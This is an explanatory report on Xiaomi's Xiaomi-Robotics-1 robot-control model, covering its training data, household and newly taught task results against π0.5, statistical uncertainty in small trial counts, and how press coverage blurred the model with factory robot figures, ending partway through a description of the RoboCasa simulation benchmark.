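# Test results for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and Xiaomi's reports of humanoid robots at work in its car factory

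## What Xiaomi published in July 2026 and how to read the numbers

On 16 July 2026 Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, household appliances and electric cars, published Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a model for controlling robots. Two days earlier it had released figures on the humanoid robots on trial in its car factory. Those figures are not test results for the model, though they are easily mistaken for them. The model's technical report, Guo, Jin, Li and colleagues' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), covers household chores, a few newly taught jobs such as refilling a printer, and simulated tasks, but no factory tests.

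### The order of the announcements

The factory news came first, on 14 July, when Xiaomi announced that its humanoids had reached 98% success at one workstation, according to *小米披露机器人进厂新进展* from the Chinese business site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). TechNode reported the figures in English a day later in *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). On 19 July the French technology site Clubic published them under the headline furthest from the original claim, *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026), or "This Xiaomi robot works almost as well as a human in a factory".

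Xiaomi's similar model names add to the confusion. Xiaomi-Robotics-U0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-U1 are not versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Xiaomi unveiled U0, which has 38 billion parameters, on 15 July, between publishing the factory figures and releasing Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (TechNode, *Xiaomi introduces Xiaomi-Robotics-U0 for embodied AI and robot generation*, 2026). U1 followed in December. It generates and edits scenes as a robot's head and wrist cameras would show them (TechNode, *Xiaomi opens robotics model that edits training scenes across multiple cameras*, 2026).

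Guo and colleagues revised their report on 22 July, and Xiaomi opened the model to outside developers on 5 August. In November, the factory robots were in the news again for completing an eight-hour shift. By then, coverage of the model and the factory robots had begun to merge. In *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, Maxam (2026) listed the training data of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 directly beneath the factory success rates and described that data as recordings of robots, although most of it came from people.

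### What the model does and what it learned from

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It produces these in short runs. After the robot carries out some movements, the network uses new camera images to compute the next ones. Guo and colleagues built the model in three sizes, with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

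Such networks need many examples of movement, which are scarce. They usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task by remote control. This is slow and expensive, and Guo and colleagues add that the resulting recordings cluster around a narrow set of tasks and places. To get around this, they use the UMI (Universal Manipulation Interface) device, a handheld gripper with cameras. A person does an ordinary job with the device while it records the gripper's movements and the camera views. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* pointed out that this doesn't require a robot in the room.

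Pre-training, the first of two training stages, used these recordings. Xiaomi (2026) says on the model's project page that they total 100,000 hours and cover more than 1,700 scenarios in homes, commercial premises, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. A chart reproduced by The Decoder divides the hours into more than 260 tasks and 2.4 million episodes, which works out at about two and a half minutes an episode. At the industrial sites, the closest the model's published record comes to a factory, people made the recordings with grippers they held themselves, and the model did not run a robot.

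From recordings alone, the network would learn how to move but not what the movements were for. Nobody could label 100,000 hours by hand, so Guo and colleagues cut the recordings into pieces of equal length and used another AI model, Qwen3.5-27B, to describe how the grippers and objects changed over each piece. The labelling took roughly two weeks. The network then learned to take a view of the scene and a description of how it should change, and to generate the movements that produce that change. One training sample in ten was ordinary image-and-text material, included to preserve the network's existing understanding of pictures and language.

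At the end of this stage the model can predict how a handheld gripper should move. It has not yet controlled a robot, and it expects descriptions where people give orders. Post-training, the second stage, deals with both gaps. It used about 10,000 hours of data:

- Over 7,200 hours came from Xiaomi's own robots, wheeled ones with arms and stationary ones with two arms, which the company says it recorded in real homes.
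- Over 1,000 hours came from UMI devices, with instructions written by people.
- The rest came from robot datasets that other groups had already made public.

The hours understate the weight of Xiaomi's own robot data. During post-training, 85% of the samples came from it.

What the model learned from people remains usable on a robot because Guo and colleagues recorded each arm movement relative to the gripper's current position and aligned the gripper's axes across all the devices. Moving the gripper forward therefore gives similar numbers whether a person or a robot arm moves it. Some robots also have wheels or a movable waist, and training leaves out the numbers for any part a given robot lacks.

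To study how performance grows with data and model size, Guo and colleagues pre-trained on at most about 20,000 of the 100,000 hours of handheld recordings, because their computing budget was limited. The models in their household tests come from that study, so the results are evidence about what 20,000 hours of recordings can do. Any conclusion about the full collection is an extrapolation.

### Rates, points and intervals

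A success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task, so a robot that fails at the last step scores the same as one that never moves. For the newly taught tasks, Guo and colleagues therefore also give a progress score, which awards partial credit from 0 to 100%. For example, loading a washing machine has five steps worth 20% each: open the door, bring the laundry basket over, transfer the clothes, take the basket away, and close the door. A robot that does everything except close the door gets a progress score of 80%. The progress score helps show where a robot goes wrong, but it is a poor guide to how often the robot could be left to do the task unsupervised.

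The steps can have different weights. In the phone-packing task, a robot earns a total of 20% for getting the phone into the box and 30% for closing the lid at the end. People chose these weights, and different ones would give a different average for the same attempts.

An improvement can be reported in percentage points or as a relative gain, and the two figures can look very different. On RoboDojo, one of the simulation benchmarks, the best previous success rate was 8.80% and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 reached 13.93%. That is a rise of 5.13 percentage points, or a relative gain of 58%. Xiaomi's results table uses the 58% figure. Both are correct, but a relative gain makes an improvement look larger when the starting value is low. On another benchmark, RoboCasa365, the model gained 10.8 points, more than twice as many, but the relative gain was only 23% because the previous best was already 46.6%.

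Then there is luck. Suppose a robot succeeds in 7 attempts out of 10. Its long-run success rate might be 70%, but a robot that succeeds half the time will also have runs like that, and so will one that succeeds 85% of the time. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fits the observed result. For small numbers of attempts a common choice is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

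Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the formula gives 0.64 ± 0.25, or roughly 40% to 89%. With the same 70% rate over 100 attempts, the range would be 60% to 78%.

This matters because robot tests are slow and the numbers of attempts are small. Guo and colleagues ran 10 trials per task for each model on the newly taught tasks, and they give no confidence intervals. With so few trials, a score of 7 against 4 on a single task could easily come from two equally good robots (the interval for 4 out of 10 runs from 17% to 69%). Differences that recur across several tasks deserve more trust. Even then, the interval covers only chance variation under the test conditions, not how results would change in a different kitchen or with a different washing machine.

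### Three kinds of test

The out-of-the-box tests are the most relevant to a buyer. Guo and colleagues took the model as it stood after post-training and had it tidy and pack new objects in rooms where it had not been trained. The post-training data did include the same kinds of task, so "unseen" refers only to the rooms and objects.

Fine-tuning means further training on demonstrations of a particular task. Xiaomi's own robot data contained no examples of the four tasks, but the model received between 36 and 144 hours of demonstrations across them before testing. A good result therefore shows that the model learns new tasks quickly, not that it could do them without this training.

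In simulation, the model controls a virtual arm in software, so a laboratory can run thousands of attempts and compare its results with those of other groups on identical tasks. Before the test, the model usually trains on the benchmark's own demonstrations, with 100 for each task in RoboCasa365 and 500 for each of ten tasks in VLABench, a benchmark of instructions that need interpretation. Some parts of these benchmarks leave certain objects or combinations of steps out of the training, to test whether the model can handle them anyway. A simulated success rate is a fair way to rank models, but it is much less reliable for predicting how often a real robot would complete the same task.

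The factory figures are separate from these groups. They describe particular robots at particular stations on a working production line, and no other model did the same job for comparison.

### The models used for comparison

The main outside comparison is with π0.5, a VLA that the American company Physical Intelligence published in April 2025. The choice is sensible in one respect, because the company's fine-tuning code is public and Guo and colleagues followed its official procedure. But π0.5 was fifteen months old when Xiaomi's report came out, and Physical Intelligence had since published two successors, π*0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026. Guo and colleagues cite both but did not test against them. Beating π0.5 therefore does not show that Xiaomi is ahead of Physical Intelligence's current work. The simulation benchmarks also include more recent models from other groups, and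 the competition there is stronger.

Xiaomi's own earlier model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0, is the other regular comparison. Xiaomi (2026) released it on 12 February and added the full post-training code on 27 April. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, Cai, Guo, He and colleagues (2026) describe a model designed above all for fast, smooth movement in real time. They trained it for asynchronous execution, in which the network works out the next movements while the robot is still carrying out the current ones. The versions that Xiaomi posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have about 5 billion parameters, close to the middle size of the new model. Its pre-training data came from robots, not handheld grippers. Xiaomi changed other parts of the training as well as the data between the two generations, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the new data.

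### What outsiders can check

On launch day, Xiaomi promised to open the code and the weights (the trained parameters) in the near future, according to *小米发布具身基座模型Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). The release came on 5 August. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that it covers everything from post-training on real robots to running the model, includes code for the benchmark evaluations, and has pages on GitHub and Hugging Face. The article mentions the training data, including more than 100,000 hours of UMI recordings, but does not list any of it as part of the release or give the licence terms.

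The simulation scores are the easiest of Xiaomi's results to check, because another laboratory can run the same evaluation. A group with a suitable robot can also teach the model a new job and see how quickly it learns. Because the group would use its own demonstrations and washing machine, this would test the general claim but not the exact percentage. The household results are harder to repeat because they depend on Xiaomi's robots and the rooms it chose. An outsider would need the recordings, or a collection of similar size, to retrace how performance grew with pre-training data. Outsiders cannot use the August release to check the factory figures, which depend on counts Xiaomi made in its own plant.

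## Household tasks in rooms the robot had not seen

For the out-of-the-box test, Guo and colleagues chose four household chores: putting shoes away, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The rooms and objects were new to the robot. The 5.1-billion-parameter model, which they used for most of the experiment, completed 75% of its attempts, and the largest model completed 79%.

Post-training covered all four chores, and Xiaomi lists tidying a sofa and sorting a shoe cabinet among the tasks in its robot recordings. Guo and colleagues publish the scored steps for the four newly taught tasks but not for the household chores, so it is not clear how tidy the sofa had to be for an attempt to count as a success.

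### Predicting movements in recordings

Before testing any robot, Guo and colleagues measured how well the model predicted human movements. They pre-trained the 5.1-billion-parameter model four times, on roughly 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and all 20,000 hours of handheld recordings. They then gave each version recordings kept out of training and compared the movements it generated with those the person had made.

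To generate a movement, the network starts from random numbers and corrects them in five steps until they describe a short run of gripper motion. The score is the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (predicted value − actual value)²

Here N is the number of values compared. Because of the squaring, a miss twice as large counts four times as much.

Error on the held-out recordings was lower with more data. With 2,500 and 5,000 hours, it fell at first and then began to rise. This is overfitting, in which the network keeps getting better at reproducing the recordings it trains on while getting worse on others. Guo and colleagues stopped both runs early. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours, the error kept falling, and it fell faster with 20,000.

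Guo and colleagues trained networks of all three sizes on the same 20,000 hours of recordings. Each larger network predicted movements more accurately, but increasing the network's size made less difference than increasing the amount of data. They suggest that a network with a few billion parameters may already be large enough for the available recordings, so more recordings would help most.

Low error on recordings does not guarantee that a robot will perform well. There is usually more than one good way to pick up a shoe, and a good grasp that differs from the recorded one still adds to the error. A wrong prediction also doesn't change what happens next in a recording, whereas a real robot that nudges the shoe has to adjust to its new position.

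*HiFi-UMI* (2026), which covers a different model, found that progress on familiar kinds of recordings overstates progress on new tasks. It describes a model pre-trained on 4,000 hours of handheld recordings and tests its predictions on ten tasks absent from those recordings. The error on the new tasks fell as pre-training went on, but more slowly than the error on held-out recordings of the familiar kind. It followed a power law with an exponent of 0.095, so each doubling of pre-training cut the error by about 6%. The pace also differed between families of tasks, depending on which kinds of interaction the recordings contained.

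### What pre-training adds on a real robot

To test whether better predictions led to better robot performance, Guo and colleagues put the four pre-trained models through identical post-training. For comparison, they added a fifth model that started from Qwen3-VL, the image-and-language model underlying all the versions. This model skipped the pre-training on movements, which used the handheld grippers, but still learned from robot recordings during post-training.

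Without that stage, the robot succeeded in 26% of attempts. Its success rate was 53% with 2,500 hours of handheld recordings, 69% with 10,000 hours and 75% with 20,000. With 5,000 hours, the rate was between 53% and 69%.

Success on the shoe task rose most, from 0% without movement pre-training to 75% with 20,000 hours of it. Guo and colleagues report that pre-training helped most with contact-rich work like this, which depends heavily on how the gripper and the object press against each other. If the overall figure is a plain average of the four tasks, success on the other three also rose, from about 35% to 75%.

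This is the only test Xiaomi has published that isolates the effect of the handheld recordings. Only the pre-training changes, while the network and post-training stay the same, unlike in the comparisons with π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0. The rise from 26% to 75% is therefore good evidence that robots can learn from movements people recorded without a robot.

Part of the gain could still come from the amount of training rather than from the recordings themselves. The pre-trained models had more training overall, and Guo and colleagues did not give the fifth model longer post-training to compensate. They also did not pre-train a model on a similar amount of teleoperated robot data, so the experiment does not show whether a model learns as much from an hour of handheld-gripper recordings as from an hour of robot data. The gripper recordings are probably much cheaper to make, which may matter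 more.

The household test included no outside models, so the 75% shows how far Xiaomi's own model improved but not how π0.5 would have performed in the same rooms.

### Larger models

Guo and colleagues also ran the household test with all three model sizes, each pre-trained on 20,000 hours. The 2.6-billion-parameter model succeeded in 61% of attempts, the 5.1-billion model in 75% and the 10.5-billion model in 79%.

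Model size mattered more here than the prediction errors had suggested. Moving from the smallest model to the middle one added 14 points, more than twice the 6 points from the last doubling of the data. Over a wider range, the two effects are about equal. Roughly four times the parameters added 18 points, and four times the recordings, from 2,500 to 10,000 hours, added 16. The prediction errors fit The Decoder's headline about more data beating bigger models, but the robot results do not really support it, even though the article said the same pattern appeared with physical robots. In their summary of the robot results, Guo and colleagues describe data and model size as complementary ways to improve.

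Overall success rose from 75% to 79% when the model doubled in size, and the shoe task accounts for the entire gain. Success with shoes rose from 75% to 92%, which adds a little over 4 points to a plain average of the four tasks. Success at tidying the sofa fell from 80% to 77%.

### How much could be luck

Guo and colleagues do not say how many times the robot attempted each task in the household test. The ten trials per task they mention elsewhere apply to the newly taught tasks.

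The rounded percentages allow only a guess at the number of attempts. The shoe scores of 58%, 75% and 92% fit 7, 9 and 11 successes out of 12, although 24 or 36 attempts would also fit. The sofa scores of 80% and 77% cannot come from 12 attempts, but they match 24 and 23 successes out of 30. The number of attempts may have differed between chores, or the testers may have counted each object separately in some of them.

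If there were only 12 attempts with the shoes, Wilson's formula would give a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 24% for no successes and 47% to 91% for 9 successes. These intervals do not overlap, so even a test this small would show that pre-training helped. The interval for the largest model's 11 successes would be 65% to 99%, which overlaps heavily with the middle model's, so the largest model's apparent advantage could be chance.

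The rise from 69% to 75% with the last doubling of the data may also be luck. Guo and colleagues would have needed about 430 attempts with each model, or more than 100 per chore, to rule that out at the usual 95% level. If they made 40 attempts with each model, 10 per chore, the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 26.

The four pre-trained models finished in order of how much data they had received, and the one with the most data did best. If the amount of data made no difference, this order would occur by chance one time in 24. More data therefore probably improves performance, but how much the last increase in data helped remains uncertain.

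### Whether the gains are levelling off

Xiaomi writes on its project page that the gains "show no signs of saturation" and that success rises "steadily and predictably". Its Hugging Face announcement is slightly more cautious, claiming "no clear sign of performance saturation". In the technical report, Guo and colleagues base the claim on the 6-point gain from the last doubling of the data, and they acknowledge that the gains shrink as the data grows.

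Counted by the hour, they get smaller very quickly:

| Hours of handheld recordings | Overall success | Points gained per 1,000 added hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | – |
| 2,500 | 53% | 10.8 |
| 10,000 | 69% | 2.1 |
| 20,000 | 75% | 0.6 |

An hour of recording in the last batch helped about one eighteenth as much as an hour in the first, which matters to anyone paying people to record with handheld grippers in their kitchens.

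"No signs of saturation" is still a fair description of the results up to 20,000 hours, as far as an unknown number of attempts can support it. The gain per hour fell, but improvements from scale normally come with each doubling of the data, and measured that way the slowdown is mild. The success rate rose by an average of 8 points per doubling between 2,500 and 10,000 hours, then by 6 points with the next doubling. The failure rate is stronger evidence for Xiaomi's claim. It fell from 47% at 2,500 hours to 31% at 10,000 and 25% at 20,000, a steady drop of about a fifth per doubling.

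The word "predictably" is harder to defend, because Guo and colleagues report the scores in order but don't report forecasting any of them. A prediction would require fitting a formula to the smaller models' scores, using it to forecast a larger model's score, and then testing that model.

### From 20,000 hours to 100,000

The curve stops at 20,000 hours, and Xiaomi has published no household success rate for a model pre-trained on all 100,000. Reaching 100,000 hours takes about 2.3 more doublings. If each removed another fifth of the failures, the success rate would be near 85%. This extrapolation assumes that the remaining 80,000 hours are as useful as the first 20,000. They might be less useful if they mostly repeat the same jobs in similar rooms, or more useful if they add kinds of movement that the smaller set lacked. The uneven progress across task families in *HiFi-UMI* suggests that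 the content of the extra hours would matter as well as their number.

Guo and colleagues disclose the 20,000-hour limit, but it fits awkwardly with their argument that robotics is short of data, because in this experiment they had five times as many recordings as they could use.

On its project page, Xiaomi describes the model as trained on more than 100,000 hours of data, then presents the household results by share of the data. It doesn't explain that "100%" in those results means 20,000 hours, so a reader could reasonably take it to mean 100,000.

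Press reports repeated the mix-up. On launch day, 辛 (2026), in *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law* on the Chinese technology site IT168, correctly gave the range of the data experiment as 2,500 to 20,000 hours, but credited the 100,000 hours with confirming a "scaling law" for robots, meaning a dependable improvement as data and models grow. 三北 (2026), in *小米扔深水炸弹* for the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (Zhidx), similarly presented results from up to 20,000 hours as proof of what 100,000 hours could do. The Decoder reported the rise from about 25% to 75% without mentioning the 20,000-hour limit.

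The household models were also trained on less robot data than the headline figures imply. To reduce overfitting, Guo and colleagues used only a varied subset of Xiaomi's own robot recordings for post-training in this experiment, and they do not say how large it was. A model trained on all the recordings might do better in an unfamiliar living room, or it might overfit and do worse.

Xiaomi provides one uncut video of a longer household job, in which a robot spends more than ten minutes moving around a room and packing a suitcase. The video shows that the robot can do the job, but one successful run is very little evidence of how often it would succeed.

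## Four new tasks taught from a few hours of demonstrations

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had already trained on the four household chores in other rooms. To test how quickly it could learn new tasks, Guo and colleagues gave it robot demonstrations of four: packing a phone, refilling a printer, loading a washing machine and packing a box. After an average of nine hours of demonstrations per task, it completed 75% of its attempts. π0.5 completed 40% after the same amount of demonstrations.

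### What the robot had to do

In phone packing, the robot puts a phone and its instruction manual into a box and closes the lid. Guo and colleagues included it because the two arms have to work together.

Refilling the printer also takes two arms. The robot picks up a stack of paper, passes it from one gripper to the other, slides one end into the tray and pushes in the rest. Paper bends when the robot handles it, so the network can't infer where the far edge of the stack is from the gripper's position alone.

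Loading the washing machine takes five steps, from opening the door to closing it again, and the robot has to move around the room as well as use its arms. Long tasks are hard to complete because every step has to succeed. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish all five only 59% of the time.

Box packing mainly tests language understanding. The instruction specifies five objects, and the robot has to pick out each one and put it in the box.

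The tasks are new in that Xiaomi's own robot recordings contain none of them. Guo and colleagues do not make this claim about the recordings that people made with handheld grippers, which cover a wide range of tasks in homes and workplaces. Some of those recordings may well show people loading a washing machine or packing a box, in which case the model had already learned from similar movements, though not from a robot making them.

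### Training and testing

The larger set of demonstrations totaled 144 hours, an average of 36 hours per task. For the smaller set, Guo and colleagues took a quarter of the data for each task, 36 hours in total. The smaller set averaged nine hours per task, but printer refilling had the most, at 10.3 hours, so The Decoder's statement that each task had less than ten hours is incorrect for that task.

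Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on all four tasks together, then ran 10 attempts at each task in each setting. They ran the same number with π0.5 and Xiaomi's earlier model, Xiaomi-Robotics-0. Each model made 40 attempts per setting, for a total of 240 across all models and settings.

The training methods differed slightly. Both Xiaomi models used the asynchronous method from *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, while Guo and colleagues trained π0.5 with Physical Intelligence's official procedure. The tests therefore compare complete systems, including their training methods.

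Ten attempts per task is a common number in this field. *GeoMem-VLA* (2026), which describes another robot model, also uses ten, and starts every model from the same arrangements of objects. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), on a model for desktop work, uses 30 attempts per task with matched starting conditions. Matching matters because a phone lying at an awkward angle can make an attempt fail. Guo and colleagues do not say whether they matched starting conditions, or whether the printer and washing machine were the ones in the demonstrations.

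They also give no time limits. In *Meituan-Robotics-0*, folding a garment counts as a success only if the robot finishes within 120 seconds. Without a time limit, a robot that refills the printer in half a minute scores the same as one that takes ten minutes.

### The results

Xiaomi gives these success rates on its project page:

| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
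|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

The hours in the table are totals for all four tasks.

That table omits Xiaomi-Robotics-0, but Guo and colleagues include it in a chart in the technical report. With the small set of demonstrations, it never finished loading the washing machine, and its success rate on the printer task was at most 20%. With the large set, it matched the other two models' 100% at box packing. Its overall success rate was lower than Xiaomi-Robotics-1's with both sets.

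The models did about equally well at box packing, where Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had one more success than π0.5 with the small set and the same number with the large one. On the other three tasks combined, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 22 of 30 trials with the small set, against 9 for π0.5, and in 24 against 11 with the large set. Xiaomi's advantage is therefore in handling objects and moving around, while π0.5 could learn to pick out the right objects from an instruction about as well as Xiaomi-Robotics-1 could.

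Guo and colleagues report that π0.5 had trouble with the first step of the laundry task, opening the washing machine.

### Why progress can be 90% when success is 75%

With the small set, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had an average progress score of 90% and π0.5 had 66%. These are much higher than the success rates because failed attempts also earn points. In phone packing, the points are as follows:

| Step | Points |
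|---|---|
| Grasp the phone | 10 |
| Put the phone in the box | 10 |
| Grasp the instruction manual | 30 |
| Put the manual in the box | 10 |
| Grasp the lid | 10 |
| Close the lid | 30 |

Picking up the manual counts three times as much toward the progress score as picking up the phone, presumably because a thin booklet is harder to grip. A robot that in all ten attempts did everything except close the lid would have a progress score of 70% and a success rate of zero.

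Together, the two averages show how far the failed attempts got. Assuming that every success earned the full 100 points, then for Xiaomi-Robotics-1

75% × 100 + 25% × x = 90

where x is the average score of a failed attempt. This gives x = 60. The same sum for π0.5 gives 43. So Xiaomi's model failed less often, and when it did fail it had usually got further.

In laundry loading, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts with the small set, and its progress score was 96%. Each step is worth 20 points, so it lost 40 points, or two steps, over the ten attempts. Each of the two failed attempts must have missed at least one step, so each missed exactly one, most likely the last, closing the door. Someone standing nearby could shut the door in a second, so for them 96% is a fair measure of how much work the robot saved.

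In the printer task, the last 10 points are for returning both arms to their resting position after the paper is in the tray. Guo and colleagues do not say whether an attempt counted as a success if the robot filled the tray but did not return both arms.

### How much of the lead could be luck

Across the four tasks, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts with the small set, and π0.5 succeeded in 16. Wilson's formula gives 95% confidence intervals of 60% to 86% for Xiaomi's model and 26% to 55% for π0.5. With the large set, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 34 attempts and π0.5 in 21, with intervals of 71% to 93% and 37% to 67%. The two models' intervals do not overlap with either set, so chance is unlikely to explain why Xiaomi's model did better on these four tasks.

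The size of the lead is much less certain. Xiaomi describes its 75% as "nearly doubling" the π0.5 result, which is correct for the attempts it ran, but the interval for the difference runs from 13 to 52 percentage points.

Results for single tasks are even less certain. The largest gap with the small set was at the printer, where Xiaomi's model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and π0.5 in 2 of 10. The intervals for these success rates, 40% to 89% and 6% to 51%, overlap. If the nine successes were randomly distributed among the twenty attempts, Xiaomi's model would get seven or more of them about 3% of the time. That would be fairly persuasive if the printer were the only task, but one such gap is less surprising among the eight comparisons in the table.

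The consistency across comparisons is more convincing, with Xiaomi's model ahead in seven of the eight and level in the other. Combining the two settings also helps, although it mixes models with different amounts of training. On the printer task, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 13 of 20 combined trials and π0.5 in 4 of 20, with intervals of 43% to 82% and 8% to 42%.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1's success rate at the printer fell from 70% to 60% with four times as many demonstrations, while π0.5's stayed at 20%. The drop amounts to one attempt, so it isn't evidence that the extra data did harm, but there is also no sign that the data helped. More demonstrations of the same kind may not improve how either model handles paper.

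Guo and colleagues conclude that, across the four tasks, all the models benefit from more demonstrations. That seems likely, but the evidence is weak. Xiaomi's model gained four successes out of 40, and π0.5 gained five. For Xiaomi's model, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 27.

They also call Xiaomi-Robotics-1 "substantially more data-efficient". The best evidence is that it succeeded 30 times with 36 hours of demonstrations, while π0.5 succeeded 21 times with 144 hours. The claim is probably right, though the interval for the difference in success rates, about 1 to 41 percentage points, only just excludes zero.

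None of these intervals accounts for the choice of tasks. Xiaomi chose the four tasks, and they are a small sample of what someone might want to teach a robot. On other tasks, such as folding clothes or plugging in cables, the lead might have been larger or might have disappeared.

### Xiaomi's head start

The models started from different points. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had completed both stages of its training, which included more than 7,200 hours of recordings from Xiaomi's own robots, 200 times as much as the small set of demonstrations. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 from the base model that Physical Intelligence released, and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 from its pre-trained version.

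How much this matters depends on the robots in the test. Guo and colleagues do not name them, but the tasks call for the same kinds of robots as in Xiaomi's recordings, a mobile one for the laundry and a two-armed one for the phone. Xiaomi probably used the robots it had been recording with. If so, its model had already learned how their arms respond and what their camera images look like, while π0.5 had to learn this from the 36 hours along with the tasks.

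Guo and colleagues credit the lead to both stages of training, but the result does not show how much of it came from the handheld recordings. Those recordings helped in the household test and probably help here too. Guo and colleagues could have isolated their effect on the new tasks by fine-tuning a version of their model trained without them, or by training π0.5 on the 7,200 hours of robot data before fine-tuning it.

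A laboratory with a different make of robot should care which training stage produced the result, because it would be in roughly the same position as π0.5 in this test, and Xiaomi's lead might shrink on its robot. A company that buys a Xiaomi robot may not care, because it benefits from both stages.

Physical Intelligence's newer π0.7 was not in the test, so its score on the same 36 hours is anyone's guess.

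### Tests by outside groups

Xiaomi opened the model to outside developers in August, TechNode reported, so other laboratories can try it on their own robots. The outside results published so far seem to come from simulation. For example, *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the model in simulated kitchens.

*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful outside test for judging Xiaomi's head start. It built simulated homes based on a real one and fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and other models to control a simulated AgiBot G1, another company's two-armed robot on a mobile base. The training data totaled 101.8 hours, with 50 demonstrations for most tasks and 10 for each of the longest.

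On 26 tasks with explicit instructions, such as taking a hat from the sofa and hanging it on a coat rack, Xiaomi's model had an average progress score of 18.1%, the highest of the eleven models that Mao and colleagues tested without a separate AI planner. π0.5 scored 13.1%. With 30 attempts per task, this comparison includes far more attempts than Xiaomi's own.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 was much worse than π0.5 at recovering from mistakes. Mao and colleagues started some attempts just after something had gone wrong, such as a missed grasp or a knocked-over object, and Xiaomi's model scored 5.8% on these while π0.5 scored 20.3%. Xiaomi's model did better when someone interfered or the lighting changed, for instance when the coffee machine moved while the robot was pouring beans into it, scoring 21.6% to π0.5's 8.1%. The two were almost level over all five kinds of test, which also included working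 out what needed doing without an explicit instruction, at 12.4% and 11.9%.

This independently supports the claim that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 learns physical tasks better than π0.5, though the lead is 5 points rather than 35. The gap might be smaller because some of Xiaomi's advantage came from knowing its own robots. But the tasks were also much harder and the scoring was different, so the two gaps can't be compared directly.

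Mao and colleagues then tested three other systems on a physical G1, but not Xiaomi's model. All three had lower average scores on the real robot than in simulation. The better of the two robot models they tried fell from 17.8% to 13.5%. Xiaomi's model might also score lower on a real robot, but it might not, because so much of its training came from the real world.

Xiaomi has one real-world result from an outside contest, held at the 2026 workshops of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Robotics Team Wins Double Champion* reports that an anonymous Xiaomi entry called "my16" came first on a set of 30 very difficult tasks, with a success rate of 40.89%. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's chief executive, announced the result under that code name, and the entry may not have been Xiaomi-Robotics-1. The score is still a reason to be cautious about the 75%, because even the best entry failed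 more often than it succeeded on tasks that somebody else had chosen.

### The suitcase video

Xiaomi's uncut film of a robot packing a suitcase runs for more than ten minutes, much longer than most robot demonstrations. Guo and colleagues say that the robot packed the suitcase autonomously, but they do not say whether the model had extra training for the task. It is therefore unclear whether the film belongs with the household tests or the newly taught tasks.

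Because the footage has no cuts, Xiaomi could not have joined the good parts of several attempts together, or stopped the camera while someone put a dropped shirt back within reach. A long job also requires each movement to be more reliable than a short one does. Suppose, for illustration, that packing the suitcase takes 30 movements and that one mistake ruins the attempt. A robot that gets each movement right 90% of the time would finish only about 4% of its attempts, while one that gets each right 98% of the time would finish about 55%. In practice a robot can often try again after a missed grasp, so it need not be quite that reliable, but it does have to notice the miss and carry on.

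A film of one success doesn't establish how often the robot succeeds. Wilson's formula gives an interval of 21% to 100% for one success in one attempt. That assumes Xiaomi filmed the robot once and would have published the film whatever happened, but companies usually choose which film to show. A robot that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. A film of that success would look the same as a film of a robot that packs the suitcase every time. Xiaomi would have to publish how many times the robot tried for readers to distinguish the two.

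## RoboCasa and RoboCasa365, simulated kitchen tasks

When Xiaomi published its technical report, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest score on both kitchen benchmarks, with 74.5% on RoboCasa and 57.4% on RoboCasa365. Its lead on RoboCasa was 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be luck. On RoboCasa365 it led by 10.8 points, most of which came from tasks missing from the benchmark's training data.

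Before each test, Guo and colleagues trained the model on demonstrations supplied with the benchmark, so neither score is an out-of-the-box result like those from the household test.

### How RoboCasa works

*RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator with 120 kitchens, which combine 10 floor plans with 12 styles, and about 2,500 objects. An atomic task needs one skill, such as turning a knob or opening a drawer, while a composite task needs several in a row. The simulator came with 25 atomic and 75 composite tasks, but the score that laboratories usually compare covers only 24 of the atomic ones. The omitted task is driving to a given spot in the kitchen, because the software that produces most of the training data could not generate examples of it.

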